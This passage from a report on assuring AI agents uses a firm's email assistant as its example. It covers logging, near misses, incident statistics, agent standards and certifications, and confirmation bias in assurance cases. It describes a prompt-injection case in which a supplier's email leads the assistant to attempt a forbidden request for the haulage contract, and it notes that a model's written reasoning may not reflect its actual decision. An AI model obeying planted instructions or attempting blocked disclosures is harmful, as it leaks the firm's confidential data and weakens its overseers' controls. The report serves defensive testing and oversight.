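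Logs record how the assistant behaves with real emails, including kinds the testers didn't think of. AIUC recommends recording the inputs and outputs, the content the agent retrieved, each tool call with its parameters and result, the permissions it used, and every approval or refusal. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its action. For the email assistant, the important log entries are those showing that the model read the supplier's message, requested the haulage contract as an attachment and was refused.

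That refusal is a near miss. Nothing left the firm, which is evidence that the check works, but the model still attempts forbidden calls. The firm should count these attempts separately from leaks. If they rise from one in a thousand replies to one in fifty after an update, the model has become more dependent on the check. Forbidden disclosures that the check can't detect, such as haulage rates in the text of a reply, may have become more common too.

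Incident reports are more useful when they identify what failed and what limited the damage. AIUC proposes that firms classify each incident by its source, the type of failure, the consequences, how long detection took, the configuration involved and the control that prevented or reduced the loss. Another firm could then tell whether an attack on a similar assistant applies to its own. A report labelled only "AI data leak" would not show whether to inspect the token, the prompt or the model.

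A long period without incidents is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies in a year and the firm learns of no leak. If the firm would have noticed every leak, the leak rate for that year's mix of emails is probably below 0.03%. But the firm usually doesn't know how many suppliers tried to plant an instruction. If none did, the year didn't test prompt injection at all. If five did and all of them failed, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such attempts is still 45%.

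The firm may not learn about every successful attack either. A supplier that receives the firm's transport rates has good reason to keep quiet. The firm can check a random sample of sent messages for unreported leaks. It can also pay testers to send planted instructions to the live assistant, with harmless marked files as the target. Grzelak and colleagues include this kind of red-teaming in their assurance work at Google, alongside detection and response, vulnerability management and threat intelligence. Threat intelligence matters because a new attack on someone else's agent can weaken the firm's case before anyone has attacked the firm.

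### What do standards and audits require?

Few published documents require evidence of how an agent behaves, and their legal force is limited. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which is voluntary guidance on risks such as the hijacking of an agent's goals. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a request for information on how to secure and assess AI agents. The request creates no obligations.

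The European standards body ETSI goes further in EN 304 223, its December 2025 baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It covers AI systems in general, so a firm must work out for itself how to test an agent that sends mail.

AIUC-1 is AIUC's private certification specifically for agents. It has no legal force of its own, but a customer can require it in a contract. *What is AIUC-1*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists requirements for both tests and documents. HITRUST, another private certification body, has a requirement for AI systems in general that also combines tests and documents.

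| Document | Tests of the system | Paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic top ten | None required | None required |
| NIST's request for information | None required | None required |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing before release and before deployment, and again after a major update | Records of the system's design and maintenance |
| AIUC-1 | Outside experts test tool calls at least every three months | Plans for security breaches and harmful outputs, with named owners |
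| HITRUST | Security assessments, such as red-teaming, at least once a year | Policies and procedures for an assessor to examine |

A plan for notifying customers helps a firm respond faster to a leak, but it is not evidence that the email assistant withholds the haulage contract. The tool-call test in AIUC-1 is much closer to what the firm needs. In an example of an agent that issues refunds, AIUC separates the settings that limit the agent's tools from an independent test in which someone attempts unauthorised actions and access to restricted data. AIUC also leaves the decision to deploy with the institution that uses the agent, not the assessor.

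Certification involves several organisations, so a buyer should check which one tested the agent. According to Schellman, which performs AIUC-1 audits, AIUC first helps the applicant fix gaps, then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. The auditor assesses the evidence afterwards. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. That audit alone would show how the supplier runs its business, but most of the evidence on the agent's behaviour comes from AIUC's tests.

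AIUC has an interest in the result because it wrote the standard and helped prepare the applicant before testing the agent. The independent review *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* argues that the certificate's value will depend on the scheme's structure, governance and acceptance. A buyer should therefore ask for the test report as well as the certificate. The report should state the model version and permissions, the number of attempts, and whether the testers adapted their attacks to the agent.

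### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Someone who has to argue that a system is secure tends to look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection to safety cases, the equivalent documents for physical hazards. She argued that analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

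In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". A firm could make the same mistake with an email assistant that has worked well for a year, by recording the clean runs in detail and dismissing the one odd attachment as a fault in the test.

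Defenders of assurance cases reply that writing an argument down lets other people find its weak points. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes outside assessments that check whether a developer's conclusions are well supported, which can include repeating the tests and reviewing the methods. AIUC also recommends that people who didn't build the system challenge the choice of tests, thresholds and limitations.

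An outside reviewer helps only if the case includes the evidence against the claim. If the firm leaves out the failed runs, the reviewer may find the remaining argument sound. One remedy is to decide before testing what result would defeat the claim, and then publish every result. Bhardwaj and colleagues did something similar by registering their hypotheses in advance. They reported that the predicted difference between companies did not appear, and disclosed that they had changed their main statistic for that comparison after seeing the data.

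The firm could also pay a second team to write a case that the assistant does leak, and give that team the same access and a reward for each doubt that survives. Leveson's objection is a strong reason to do this, but dropping the assurance case would not remove the bias. The firm would still have to decide whether to trust the assistant, and its reasons would be harder for others to check. The person who weighs the two cases should have the authority to stop the release and should not lose a bonus for using it.
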